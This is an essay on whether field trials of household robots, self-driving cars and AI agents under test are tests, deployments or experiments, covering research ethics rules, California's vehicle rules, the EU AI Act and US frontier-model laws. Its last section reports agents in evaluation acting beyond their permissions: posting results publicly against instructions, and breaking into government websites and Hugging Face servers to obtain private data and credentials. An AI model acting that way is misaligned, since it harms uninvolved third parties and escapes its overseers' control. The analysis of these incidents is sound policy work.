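# Should Deploying Robots and AI Agents That Are Still Under Test Be Defined as an Experiment?

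## Why does it matter whether a robot trial is called a test, a deployment or an experiment?

Robots and AI agents now do paid work in homes, streets and offices while their makers are still finding out how well they perform. A company may call this a beta test, a pilot or a deployment, while a researcher may call it an experiment. The name matters because the law attaches different duties to selling a product, trying one out, and doing research on people.

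Embodied AI is AI that senses and acts in the physical world through a body, as a household robot or self-driving car does. An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal, in software or in a body, with little step-by-step human direction. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, place embodied AI where classical robots and AI agents overlap. A factory arm falls outside that overlap because it has little autonomy, and a virtual assistant does because it has no body, though it may plan and reason. They also acknowledge that the term "embodied AI" is partly marketing, a way to set recent machines apart from older robots. A field trial is the use, in an everyday setting, of a system still under evaluation. The phrase leaves open whether the trial is testing, deployment or an experiment.

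The companies' own terms don't settle the question either. In August 2026 some San Francisco residents could hire a humanoid robot from the company Tau Robotics for $30 an hour to vacuum, clean kitchen counters and take out the trash. The paid service was also a pilot programme open to 1,000 households, according to CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen*. That autumn another American company, Sunday, sent its robot Memo into 20 homes where it had never worked before. The Chinese technology reporter 周 (2026) recounted in *狂叠近2000件衣服！华人博士造的机器人，这回真进家门干活了* that over several weeks Memo carried out 121 laundry-folding tasks on 1,860 garments without a hardware failure, and that no human operated it remotely for 99.8% of the task time. Sunday had picked the families from the waiting list of its beta test and wanted their feedback, but it also described the result as the largest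 deployment of robot manipulation in homes so far.

### Why laboratories are not enough

Much of this trouble arises because developers cannot learn everything beforehand in a laboratory or a simulation. A model trained in simulation often behaves differently in the physical world, a problem roboticists call the "reality gap". Perlo and colleagues give the example of a humanoid that fails to work out that a full glass of milk will slide off a tilted table. Laboratories have real physics, but they contain only the furniture and objects that the engineers thought of. IT之家's *美国初创公司发布机器人AI模型ACT-2，宣称在陌生家庭叠衣成功率超99%* (2026) gives the illustration of a robot that has learned to fold only jeans and may be unable to fold a scarf.

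People's behaviour is even harder to reproduce. A volunteer in a mock kitchen knows she is there to watch a robot, while a family in its third week with one has stopped watching, leaves toys on the stairs and asks it to do things nobody designed it to do. Testing software agents raises much the same problem, since a practice account has no real money in it and no real correspondents who write back. *Prototype Ethics* (Mollen, 2025), a doctoral thesis on the ethics of trying out technology in everyday settings, describes the reasoning behind such trials, which is that developers have to expose a system to the setting where people will use it because some of what they need to know is difficult or impossible to learn anywhere else.

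The size of the remaining gap depends on the task. Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the robot maker iRobot, holds that a robot technology needs ten or more years of steady improvement after the laboratory demonstration before it works 99.9% of the time, and another ten for each additional nine. *Getting Robots Deployed at Scale; Robot Demo Videos are Not Sufficient* (Brooks, 2025) presents this as a personal law based on his long career, without a supporting dataset. Sunday's progress looks faster. By July 2026 its robot folded laundry in unfamiliar homes with a success rate above 99%, IT之家 reported. But that is a single chore, and a badly folded shirt does little harm. A robot that carries hot pans past a toddler can do serious harm even if it fails only once in a thousand times.

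### The 200-home trial

An invented case helps show the differences. A company places a household robot in each of 200 homes, and each household pays. The robot works four hours a day for 30 days, or 24,000 robot-hours in total if every robot keeps to its schedule. A remote operator can take over when a robot has trouble. The company has not yet decided whether to release the robot, meaning to make it generally available.

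Suppose that on the twelfth day, in one of the homes, the robot knocks a full kettle off the counter. The water misses a neighbour's child who is visiting, and nobody is hurt. The operator takes over and parks the robot.

If the trial is a product test, the kettle incident counts as a fault. An engineer logs it, finds that the arm swings too wide near the edge of a counter, and sends a correction to all 200 robots overnight. The company may never learn that a child was in the room, because its log records the arm's position but not who was nearby.

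If the trial is a service already in use, the near miss with the kettle is a matter between a business and its customer. The household can complain, ask for its money back or cancel. A product-safety authority might take an interest, but they mostly hear about injuries and serious hazards, and the company itself first decides whether a near miss counts as a serious hazard.

If the trial is research on people, the kettle counts as an unexpected risk to somebody, and the investigators have to report it to the committee that approved the study. The committee can halt the work in every home until it has an explanation. It may also ask why nobody had told the neighbour about the study.

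| | Product test | Service in use | Research on people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority involved | Often none beforehand, unless a special law covers the trial | Product-safety and consumer-protection authorities, mostly after a problem | An ethics committee, before the first robot arrives |
| Who gives permission | The customer who joins the test programme | The customer who signs the contract | Each research subject, possibly including people who signed nothing |
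| What the company records | Faults, finished tasks, operator takeovers | Complaints, refunds, reportable accidents | Whatever the study plan lists, including harm to people |
| Who can stop it | The company | The company; the customer, for one home; an authority, by order | Each subject, for themselves; the committee, for everyone |
| What the company must show before release | That the robot meets the company's specification and any legal safety standard | Little that is new, since customers already have it | Nothing, unless a separate law makes release depend on the study |

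The last cell reflects the scope of research ethics, which protects people during a study but does not decide what a company may sell afterwards. In medicine, a drug regulator makes that decision by reviewing the trial results before a drug can be sold. Most household products need no such approval. Calling the 200-home trial research would therefore change how the company treats the families during those 30 days, but not the standard for release.

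The same robot trial can be a test, a deployment and an experiment at once. The engineers are testing the robot, the households are paying for it, and the company is gathering information about people in order to learn something. Where the law lets the company choose the description, it has an obvious reason to choose the one with the fewest duties.

### The rules for research on people

The duties in the table's last column come from rules that judges, doctors and governments wrote after researchers had abused people. In 1947 American judges at Nuremberg convicted sixteen defendants, most of them doctors, in a trial over experiments on concentration-camp prisoners and other medical crimes. Their judgment set out ten conditions for a permissible experiment, now called the Nuremberg Code, and the first is the subject's voluntary consent. The Code also limits the risk according to the humanitarian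 importance of the problem, and scientists must stop an experiment when injury or death becomes likely.

The World Medical Association, a federation of doctors' associations, adopted the Declaration of Helsinki in 1964 and last revised it in 2024. Since 1975 the Declaration has included a review by outsiders. Before starting, researchers submit their plan to an independent ethics committee, which weighs the risks, reads what participants will be told, and can refuse approval. The Declaration concerns medical research, so it doesn't cover a trial of a laundry robot unless somebody is studying health.

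In the United States the turning point was the Tuskegee study, in which government researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades to follow the disease. A national commission responded in 1979 with the Belmont Report. Its three principles are respect for persons, which leads to informed consent; beneficence, which leads to a weighing of risks and benefits; and justice, which concerns who bears the burdens of research and who gains from it. The commission also distinguished research from practice, which matters for robots. When a doctor departs from standard treatment to help a patient, novelty alone does not make the treatment research. But the commission added that radically new procedures should be formally studied early to find out whether they are safe and effective.

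These principles became binding in the US through the Common Rule, which federal departments adopted together in 1991 and revised substantially in 2017. The US Department of Health and Human Services' copy of the rule, *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), defines research as "a systematic investigation, including research development, testing, and evaluation" that is designed to "develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". A programme can meet this definition whatever its organisers call it, and the rule expressly allows that a demonstration or a service may include research.

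The 200-home trial is systematic testing, and it involves human subjects in the rule's sense, at least on a natural reading. A human subject is a living person about whom an investigator gathers and uses information through interaction or intervention, and intervention includes "manipulations of the subject or the subject's environment" for research purposes. A robot in the kitchen changes that environment considerably. Identifiable private information also counts, including behaviour in places where a person can reasonably expect that nobody is recording. Unlike the customer, a neighbour's child may not know that the robot has cameras.

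The rule does not define "generalizable", so its text does not settle whether the word applies here, and there are reasonable arguments on both sides. The company could argue that the trial is quality control because it only wants to know whether its own robot works. But if it uses the 200 homes to learn how robots should behave in homes it has never seen, it is generalising in the ordinary sense of the word.

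The Common Rule covers only research that a federal department conducts, supports or otherwise regulates, so for most companies the question never comes up. A university that ran the 200-home trial on a federal grant would need its subjects' informed consent and approval from an institutional review board, the American name for an ethics committee. The board may waive consent if the research poses no more than minimal risk, the waiver does not harm the subjects' rights and welfare, and the work is impracticable without it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026). A company that ran the same trial with its own money would need neither approval nor consent under the Common Rule, but other research rules could still apply. The Food and Drug Administration has its own rules for medical products,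 which might cover a robot that lifts patients. The Common Rule also leaves room for stricter state law, and Maryland holds research on people within the state to the federal standard whoever pays for it.

The 2017 revision of the rule, which officials call the 2018 version, was still in force when the Congressional Research Service updated its overview in April 2026. HHS's *Statement of Regulatory Priorities for Fiscal Year 2026* lists clearer terminology and wider exemptions for certain low-risk research among the revisions under consideration. The department was still working on its proposal in September, according to *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects* (Gill, 2026). None of the examples in the department's statement would bring privately funded trials under the rule, and wider exemptions might release some university trials from it.

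### The Collingridge dilemma

If regulators wait until the effects of household robots are clear, they face a difficulty that the British scholar David Collingridge described in 1980 in *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is young, people can change it cheaply, but they do not yet know which changes it needs. By the time its effects are clear, factories, habits and livelihoods depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

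The 200-home trial is still fairly easy to change, because the company can slow the robot's arm, move a camera or cancel the whole project within a week. But it cannot yet know whether children will learn to climb on the robot, or whether older customers will lose strength because they no longer carry their own washing. Somebody could measure both effects once two million robots were in use, but by then owners would have rearranged their homes around the machine, and a redesign would require a recall.

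A field trial can soften the dilemma by showing some of a robot's effects while the design is still easy to change. This is also the starting point for the philosopher Ibo van de Poel's view of new technology as a social experiment. But the benefit depends on how the company runs the trial. If it records only the shirts the robot folds, it won't learn about the robot's other effects, and if it has already promised investors a launch date, it may be unable to act on what it learns. The name matters too, because people expect that a test may fail, which few expect of a deployment.

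### Four questions that the name runs together

People who disagree about what to call a field trial are often answering different questions. One is the legal question of how existing rules classify the 200-home trial and when a robot under test becomes a product in use. A lawyer can answer that by reading statutes, and the answer may differ between the EU and California.

The definition of an experiment cannot be settled in the same way. Some writers reserve the word for a planned study with controls, while others apply it to any uncertain undertaking that people could learn from. The company's lawyer may be right that no research law applies, and a philosopher may also be right that the families are taking part in an experiment.

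Deciding whether the trial is an experiment does not settle what the company owes the families. A supermarket that moves the bread to another aisle to see how sales change is in some sense experimenting on its customers, but hardly anyone thinks it needs their consent. The kettle case is different because the water is boiling and the child doesn't know about the trial, and these facts matter more than whether the trial is called an experiment. The duties concerning risk, consent and evidence therefore have to be argued for separately.

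Whether the law should define early deployment as an experiment is a policy question, and the answer depends on how companies and regulators would respond to the definition. Someone could agree that the 200-home trial is an experiment and that the families deserve protection, but still oppose the definition because ordinary product-safety law could protect them with less paperwork. Someone else could find the word "experiment" philosophically imprecise but support the definition as the quickest way to get an independent committee to review the trial before the robots arrive.

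## How do existing rules separate testing from deployment?

California has had a law on self-driving cars, which are robots that the public encounters on the street, since 2012. On 28 April 2026, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted a thorough revision of its rules under that law, with some parts taking effect later than others. The DMV's announcement, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), described the rules as the most comprehensive in the country. The European Union's AI Act covers far more than cars and has a special category for trying out an AI system in everyday settings, but neither law addresses whether a trial is an experiment.

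### California's definition of deployment

The California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* defines deployment as the "operation of an autonomous vehicle on public roads outside of a testing program" that the department has authorised. A draft of the revision, *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), shows the longer, earlier definition in struck-out text. Under that definition, a company deployed a vehicle if, outside a testing programme, members of the public operated it or the company used it for sale, lease, paid transport or any other commercial purpose.

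The shorter definition of deployment covers cases the old one missed, because it includes everything that is not an authorised test. Suppose a company's own engineers drove an autonomous car around Los Angeles without a permit and without charging anyone. This was already illegal, because the rules forbid autonomous driving on public roads except where they specifically allow it, but it counts as deployment only under the new definition.

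The two deleted criteria, who operates the car and whether the company is paid for the ride, still limit what a company may do as testing. The California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines testing as operation by the manufacturer's employees, contractors or designees to assess, demonstrate and validate the driving system. A member of the public may ride along, but the manufacturer may not charge a fare or accept compensation from anyone else for the ride. A company that wants paying passengers therefore still needs a deployment permit.

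It is less clear whether a company is testing or deploying if it holds a testing permit but charges a fare anyway. Charging the fare breaks a condition of testing. Under the definition, the paid ride could be either an unpermitted deployment, because it falls outside the authorised programme, or a test that breaks the rules.

A carmaker could not easily turn its customers into test drivers by changing its terms of service, even though the word "designee" covers anyone the manufacturer authorises to drive. The manufacturer has to name each test driver to the DMV and put them through a training programme. A test driver must also have held a licence for three years, have caused no accident in which someone was hurt, and have no conviction for drink or drug driving in the past ten years.

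### From a safety driver to a paid service

Before testing a car on public roads, a manufacturer must test it under controlled conditions that resemble, as closely as practicable, those in which it will drive on the road. The manufacturer must also reasonably judge that the car is safe to drive in those road conditions, and show that it could pay $5 million in damages. It can then apply for a permit to test with a safety driver, who sits in the driver's seat, watches both the road and the system, and can take over immediately.

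The application includes a description of the safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk of accident, injury or death. The DMV may consult outside experts about it. After 50,000 miles of autonomous driving with a safety driver, the manufacturer may apply to test with nobody in the driver's seat. After another 50,000 miles of testing that way, it may apply for a deployment permit. It must also report its test mileage and the past year's collisions, hard braking and cases in which a car got stuck in traffic when it applies for that permit. Reaching the required mileage only entitles a manufacturer to apply, and how much the mileage proves about safety is a separate statistical question.

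The regulation has an exception to this sequence, although the DMV's announcement presents the steps as applying to everyone. A car that will always need a person in the driver's seat, such as one that drives itself on motorways and then hands back control, can go straight from safety-driver testing to deployment. The required mileage also varies with the vehicle. A goods vehicle rated at 10,001 pounds or more needs 500,000 miles at each testing stage, of which up to 400,000 may be driven elsewhere, while a vehicle with a top speed of 20 to 25 miles per hour needs only 10,000. Heavier and faster vehicles do more damage when they hit someone, although the rules don't give danger to the public as the reason for these figures.

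California sets no deadline for ending testing. A testing permit lasts two years, and the manufacturer can apply to renew it, with no stated limit on renewals. In principle, a car could stay under test for its whole working life, as long as nobody paid to ride in it.

### The EU's category for field trials

Apart from its separate rules for the largest AI models, the AI Act ties most of its duties to either placing an AI system on the market or putting it into service. Placing on the market means making the system available in the EU for the first time. Putting into service means supplying it directly to a deployer for first use, or using it oneself, for its intended purpose. A company that gives its system away is still a provider, because the definition covers supply "whether for payment or free of charge".

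The Act's definition of "deployer" excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so a family using a robot at home is not a deployer. If the company in the 200-home trial rents its robots to the families, it is making them available on the market. If it keeps control of the robots and sells a cleaning service, it is arguably using them itself and has therefore put them into service. Either way, the first morning of the trial would normally count as market entry.

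Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act excludes research, testing and development that take place before a system enters the market. A company can therefore test a prototype in its laboratory without asking an AI regulator. But the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, so calling a trial in people's homes "research" does not exempt it from the Act.

Article 3(57) of the EU AI Act defines testing in real-world conditions as a temporary test of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather reliable data and check the system against the Act's requirements. Such a test does not count as placing the system on the market or putting it into service if it meets all the conditions of Article 57 or Article 60. Article 57 covers regulatory sandboxes, programmes in which a company develops and tests a system under an authority's supervision. Article 60 covers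 real-world tests outside those sandboxes.

So a trial of a high-risk system that would otherwise count as market entry counts as a test if the company accepts a set of safeguards. Before starting, the company must write a plan covering the trial's aims, methods, location, participants, length and monitoring, and send it to the national market surveillance authority, which enforces product rules. The authority must approve both the plan and the trial, but if it doesn't reply within 30 days, they are considered approved unless national law doesn't provide for tacit approval. The company must also register the trial in an EU database, although trials in policing, migration and critical infrastructure are registered out of public view or under separate arrangements. It must be established in the EU or have a legal representative there, and it may send the trial's data outside the EU only with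 suitable safeguards.

The trial may last only as long as its aims require, up to six months. The company can extend it by another six if it notifies the authority first. Participants must give informed consent, and people who are vulnerable because of age or disability need appropriate protection. A business that takes part as a deployer must receive instructions and agree with the provider on who is responsible for what. Qualified people must oversee the trial. Participants can leave at any time and ask the company to delete their data. The authority can make unannounced inspections. The company must report serious incidents and either fix the problem or stop the trial. It remains liable for damage under ordinary law and must tell the authority how the trial ended.

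People must also be able to reverse or disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions. An employer trying out an AI agent that ranks job applicants can comply by ignoring the ranking. It is harder to see how someone testing a household robot could comply after its arm knocks a kettle off the counter, because the fall can't be undone.

Article 60 also leaves in place any ethical review that other EU or national law requires. The same trial can therefore count as testing under the AI Act and as research on people under another law, and approval from the market surveillance authority does not replace an ethics committee's review.

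### Article 60a and robots

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, amended the AI Act and changed how it applies to robots. Article 60 had covered only the systems in Annex III, a list of sensitive uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing. The regulation extended the article to high-risk AI in the products that Section A of Annex I covers, such as toys and medical devices. But it also moved machinery, the legal category that includes most robots, from Section A to Section B, which already covered cars and aircraft. The law on each kind of product sets most of the requirements for high-risk AI in Section B products, and most of the AI Act does not apply to it directly.

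The extension of Article 60 therefore does not cover robot makers. The EU AI Act's *Article 60a* applies to them instead. A member state may allow field trials of high-risk AI in Section B products if it adopts a framework for them, alone or with other states, and notifies the European Commission before using it. The company and the authority must agree on a testing plan under that framework. Most of the conditions in Article 60 still apply, including consent, qualified oversight and the six-month limit.

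The framework need not carry over approval by silence after 30 days, registration in the EU database, or the condition that people can reverse the system's decisions. Dropping the reversal condition makes sense for machines that move things. Dropping registration is harder to justify, since neighbours and journalists might want to know where a company is testing its robots. A state can still require registration in its own framework.

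The bigger difference is that a company cannot use Article 60a until a state sets up a framework. Under Article 60, a provider can apply wherever it wants to run its trial. Two neighbouring countries could therefore treat the same robot quite differently under Article 60a. Sandboxes may not help much. Each state must have at least one running by 2 August 2027, but the sandbox provisions apply to high-risk AI in Section B products only once the relevant product law contains the AI Act's requirements.

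The July regulation changed the Act's definitions only to clarify "safety component" and to add two categories of smaller company. It did not amend Article 3(57), so the rule that a field trial is not market entry still refers only to Articles 57 and 60. Read literally, the rule does not cover a robot trial under Article 60a, even one that fully complies with its national framework.

A robot company could reply that this was an oversight. Article 60a describes these trials as testing in real-world conditions, and it incorporates the paragraph of Article 60 under which testing happens before market entry. It would be strange for lawmakers to create a route for testing and then treat everyone who used it as having entered the market. The company's reading seems better given the purpose of the change, but a strict reader could object that the definition names two articles and that a trial without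 registration does not meet all the conditions of Article 60.

Correcting Article 3(57) would have limited practical effect for robots, because it would settle the matter only for the AI Act. Most of a robot's market-entry duties arise under machinery law, which has its own definition of placing on the market. Article 60a addresses this overlap by requiring trials to follow the product law, while preventing that law from blocking the testing the article is meant to allow.

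### Which robots count as high-risk

Articles 60 and 60a apply only to high-risk systems, and many robots may not qualify. The Act treats AI in a product as high-risk only if the AI is a safety component of the product or the product itself, and if an outside body must assess the product before sale.

The July regulation narrowed the meaning of "safety component" to exclude AI that serves only convenience, automation or better performance, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The household robot's software serves convenience when it chooses how to fold a shirt. But if the same software also steers the arm past a full kettle, its failure could scald somebody, so the robot probably meets the first requirement.

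The robot may not meet the other condition, which is that it must require an outside assessment. The EU's Machinery Regulation requires one for only a few kinds of machine, including those in which a machine-learning system with self-evolving behaviour performs a safety function. A robot whose software changes only when the company sends an update, and whose emergency stop is an ordinary circuit, might fall outside that group. A compulsory outside check of its Wi-Fi radio would not make it high-risk either, because the July regulation excludes assessments unrelated to health and safety.

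A company might argue that its robot isn't machinery. The Machinery Regulation excludes ordinary electrical household appliances that other EU safety laws cover, and a robot that does the laundry is arguably one. If that argument succeeded, the law on radio equipment could apply instead. That law is in Section A, so a high-risk version of the robot would then come under Article 60.

Robots that are not high-risk still have to be safe. The Machinery Regulation, which replaces an older directive in January 2027, requires manufacturers to assess the risks and meet health and safety requirements before placing a machine on the market, whether or not it uses AI. General product-safety law fills many of the gaps for consumer goods. Machinery law exempts machines built for research, but only for temporary use in laboratories. If the robots in the 200-home trial are ordinary machinery, they probably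 have to meet the full safety requirements from the first day, even if the company is still learning from them.

The AI Act's requirements for high-risk products apply only from 2 August 2028, and the Commission has until then to write matching requirements into machinery law. Before that date, a company running a field trial is checking its system against rules it does not yet have to meet.

The July regulation gives some companies a reason to prefer deployment to testing. If a company lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the deadline, it can keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. A field trial under Article 60 does not count as market entry, so it would not secure that exemption. The maker of a high-risk robot toy might therefore do better to sell a few toys in July 2028 than to test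 them. Whether makers of other robots get a similar exemption depends on the rules the Commission writes for machinery.

### What the criteria say about the 200-home trial

California's vehicle rules do not apply to household robots, but their criteria can still be tried on one.

| | California's vehicle rules | EU AI Act | The 200-home trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who operates the system | In testing, only the manufacturer's employees, contractors or designees | The provider, alone or with deployers | The company's remote operator, while families give the robot tasks |
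| Whether money changes hands | No fares or other compensation in testing | Makes no difference to market entry | Each household pays |
| Whether the trial is temporary | Two-year permits, which the company can renew | Six months, with one extension of six | 30 days |
| Who approves it | The DMV | A national authority | Nobody so far |

In California, a passenger can summon a self-driving car and enter a destination without becoming its driver. A family that tells a household robot to do the washing is in much the same position, so the company could plausibly claim that only its own staff operate the robot. But if the parents had to watch the robot and press a stop button when it went wrong, they would be doing a test driver's job without the training.

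Under California's approach, the company could not call its trial a test, because the households pay a fee. The trial would be a deployment, and the company would have had to complete the earlier stages first. In a kitchen, those stages might be several hundred hours with an employee standing beside the robot, followed by a free trial with only the remote operator on call. The remote operator would not count as a safety driver, because California requires a safety driver to sit in the vehicle.

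Under the AI Act, it is irrelevant that every household pays a fee, and 30 days is well within the time limit. If the robot is high-risk and the trial is meant to check it against the Act's requirements, the company lacks only an approved plan. With one, the trial could count as a test.

The answers would be reversed if the company charged nothing and left the robots in the homes for three years. California's criteria would allow testing to continue for as long as the DMV renewed the permit, but the EU would not allow it because Article 60 permits at most one year. The robot's arm would move the same way near the edge of a counter in both trials.

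There are reasonable arguments for California's ban on fares. A company that earns money from a trial has a motive to continue it after the results turn bad, and paying customers may assume the product is finished. Inspectors can also easily check whether a company charges fares, but this is a weak sign of how far development has progressed. A company with wealthy investors can give rides away for years if the data are worth more to it than the fares, while a small company may need the income to run a careful trial.

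Some of these criteria are facts that anybody could observe, such as who operates the robot, who pays and how long the trial lasts. But both laws also make an authority's approval part of the definition. In California, a trial without a testing permit is not legally a test, however scientific it is. In the EU, an unapproved trial loses the assurance that it does not count as market entry.

### Tesla as a borderline case

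All these criteria depend on whether the vehicle counts as autonomous, as Tesla's driving software shows. In July 2025 the company began selling rides around San Francisco in cars running Full Self-Driving (Supervised), with a person in the driver's seat supervising the software. California's Public Utilities Commission, which licenses passenger transport, had given Tesla a permit for ordinary cars with drivers, not for autonomous vehicles. Many private owners also pay for the software and supervise it themselves on public roads.

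The car industry sorts driving systems into levels. At Level 2, the car steers and brakes, but a person has to watch the road throughout. At Level 3, the person may stop watching in certain conditions but must be ready to take over, and at Levels 4 and 5, the car can drive without a person's help. California's rules on testing and deployment apply only from Level 3 up. If Tesla's software is Level 2, as the word "Supervised" in its name implies, an owner who uses it is legally neither testing nor deploying it, and a paid ride in the car is a taxi ride with driver assistance.

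The April 2026 rules make that conclusion less certain. The California DMV now defines an autonomous vehicle as one that can operate without a person's active control or monitoring, then adds that such a vehicle is "capable or designed with the goal of operating" at Level 3, 4 or 5. Tesla has said for years that it wants its cars to drive without supervision. The software that customers now supervise could therefore already make a car autonomous if the goal is enough, but not if the car must have the capability today.

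In deciding, the DMV may use any relevant information. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* gives as examples the manufacturer's demonstrations, reports from other regulators and media sources. If a company tells regulators that its system needs constant supervision but tells the public that the system drives itself, the DMV could use the public statement against the company.

If the car counted as autonomous, each trip an owner took with the software on would be a deployment and would need a deployment permit, because owners are not among Tesla's trained and registered test drivers. The paid rides would need one too, because a company may not charge for a ride in a test vehicle. Tesla's robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, opened in June 2025 with an employee in the passenger seat. In California, it would not have qualified as a test with a safety driver, who has to sit in the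 driver's seat, or as a driverless test, because Tesla charged a fare.

### Where exposure of the public plays no part

Suppose a pedestrian crosses a road in front of three cars: a test car with a trained safety driver, a private car whose owner is supervising Level 2 software and glancing at a phone, and a robotaxi with a deployment permit. The pedestrian has not consented in any of the three cases and probably cannot tell the cars apart. The safety driver's record has been checked and the robotaxi's maker has filed a safety case, but the rules on autonomous vehicles impose no requirements on the private car or its owner.

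The laws do give people like this pedestrian some protection. A Californian safety case may describe how the car interacts with other road users, and the DMV can restrict a fleet's size, speed or area when public safety requires it. A testing plan under the AI Act has to describe the population involved, and a national framework for robots must ensure a high level of protection for health and safety. But these rules apply once the authorities have classified a trial. Whether it counts as a test or a deployment doesn't depend on how many people are near the machine or how badly it could hurt them.

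In California, a permit to test self-driving cars with a safety driver costs $3,600 for up to ten cars and twenty test drivers, and each further group of up to ten cars and twenty drivers costs $50. A company could therefore apply to test 1,000 cars for $8,550. It would still be testing, although it would expose roughly a hundred times as many pedestrians and cyclists as a company with ten cars. The smaller company would no longer be testing if it charged even one passenger a dollar.

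## When does evaluating an AI agent become deploying it?

Unlike a self-driving car, which encounters the public only on public roads, a software agent can affect strangers through an internet connection while its developer believes the test is closed.

In an evaluation, a developer gives an agent a task and some tools, such as a browser or an email account, and scores the result. The tools may be imitations. If the agent books a table on a copy of a restaurant's website, the restaurant is unaffected. Using the live website makes the test more realistic, but the restaurant then holds a table that nobody will use. If the developer runs the task 500 times, the restaurant may lose an evening's business. The model may never go on sale, but each booking holds a table just as a booking by a customer's agent would.

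Developers usually try to prevent this with a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that limits what the agent can affect. The public's exposure then depends on how well the sandbox works, not only on what the developer intended.

### "Deploy" in California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It governs frontier models, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. In CounselStack's copy of the law, deploying one means making it "available to a third party for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". The definition excludes giving outsiders a model "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model".

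A company can therefore let 5,000 employees use an unreleased model every day without deploying it, because no third party has the model. Giving it to a security firm that connects it to live websites for months isn't deployment either, as long as evaluation remains the primary purpose. Evaluation doesn't have to be the only purpose, so a bank that tries out an unreleased agent on its customers' complaints might still be evaluating it, even though the customers get real replies.

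Both parts of the definition depend on who receives the model. A stranger who gets an email from an agent has not received the model, so this kind of contact is not deployment under the definition, however many people the agent writes to.

Other parts of SB 53 do apply to what happens inside a company. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework. The framework has the developer review its safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively itself, according to Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025). Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, whether or not they have deployed the model. These include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and occurs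 "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". This exempts deception in a test designed to elicit it, but arguably not deception in a test of hacking skill. Loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone, so an escaped agent that copied a stranger's files would not qualify on that ground.

New York's equivalent, the RAISE Act, will take effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 treated a developer's own use of a model as deployment, except when the use was for training or evaluation. In March 2026 the governor signed an amended version that largely follows California's law (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). A purely internal test is therefore unlikely to count as deployment in New York either.

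Lawyers describe the Act's reach differently. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) says it covers only developers who make their models available in New York, whereas *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* says it covers models "developed, deployed, or operating" there. A company that trains a model in Manhattan and never lets anyone else use it would fall under the Act only on the wider reading, and even then the duties that begin with deployment would not apply.

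### Models used only inside a company in the EU

The EU has no comparable definition of deploying a model. As with robots, its rules depend on market entry, and the AI Act mostly exempts research and testing before that point. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model also excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market".

Under the Act's preamble, a company's duties should not apply to its own model if it uses the model purely for internal processes, as long as those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. An unreleased model that summarises staff meetings would be exempt. One that screens the company's job applicants might not be, because applicants have rights in the matter even though they never use the model. A preamble guides judges but creates no duties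 of its own. Still, unlike either American definition of deployment, this one takes account of the people a model affects.

### Agents that left their tests

An incident in 2026 showed that these gaps are real. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an unreleased model built to work alone for very long periods. In one internal evaluation, the model had to find a faster way to train a small language model, a task from a public contest called the NanoGPT speedrun. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on the company's Slack, but it submitted them to the contest's public page. OpenAI quickly closed the entry, but other contestants had already seen the method, and six successive records credited it. One of the six came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was evaluating at the time. The episode seems to have harmed nobody, but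 outsiders were building on the work of a model that OpenAI had not released.

In July, OpenAI called its staff's use of this model "internal deployment", which it paused after this and similar failures. In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* defined deployers as organisations that serve models or applications to end users. OpenAI had deployed the model in the July sense once its researchers began working with it, but probably not in the October sense, unless employees count as end users.

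Other incidents were more serious. In June, OpenAI models in training and evaluation got into Australian government websites without permission. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). One of the sites was a Medicare data portal that held private information, but the agents did not reach individual medical records. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that the government learned of the breaches almost three months later.

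In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during tests of their hacking skill. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents ran code on dozens of the company's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data, along with credentials for its messaging platform. They also got into an application belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal and into part of OpenAI's own research network. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) counts four affected services besides Hugging Face.

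Most of this activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The company had reduced the safeguards to measure what its models could do. It later found that, on the same test, a model's tendency to break into infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the software and instructions of the public ChatGPT. For Hugging Face, the evaluation may therefore have been more dangerous than a release would have been, although customers would have used a released model far more often. A law that relaxes its duties during evaluation rests on the assumption that evaluating a model is less dangerous than releasing it.

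According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), one of OpenAI's teams saw forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, and the staff on call decided the evaluation did not need to stop.

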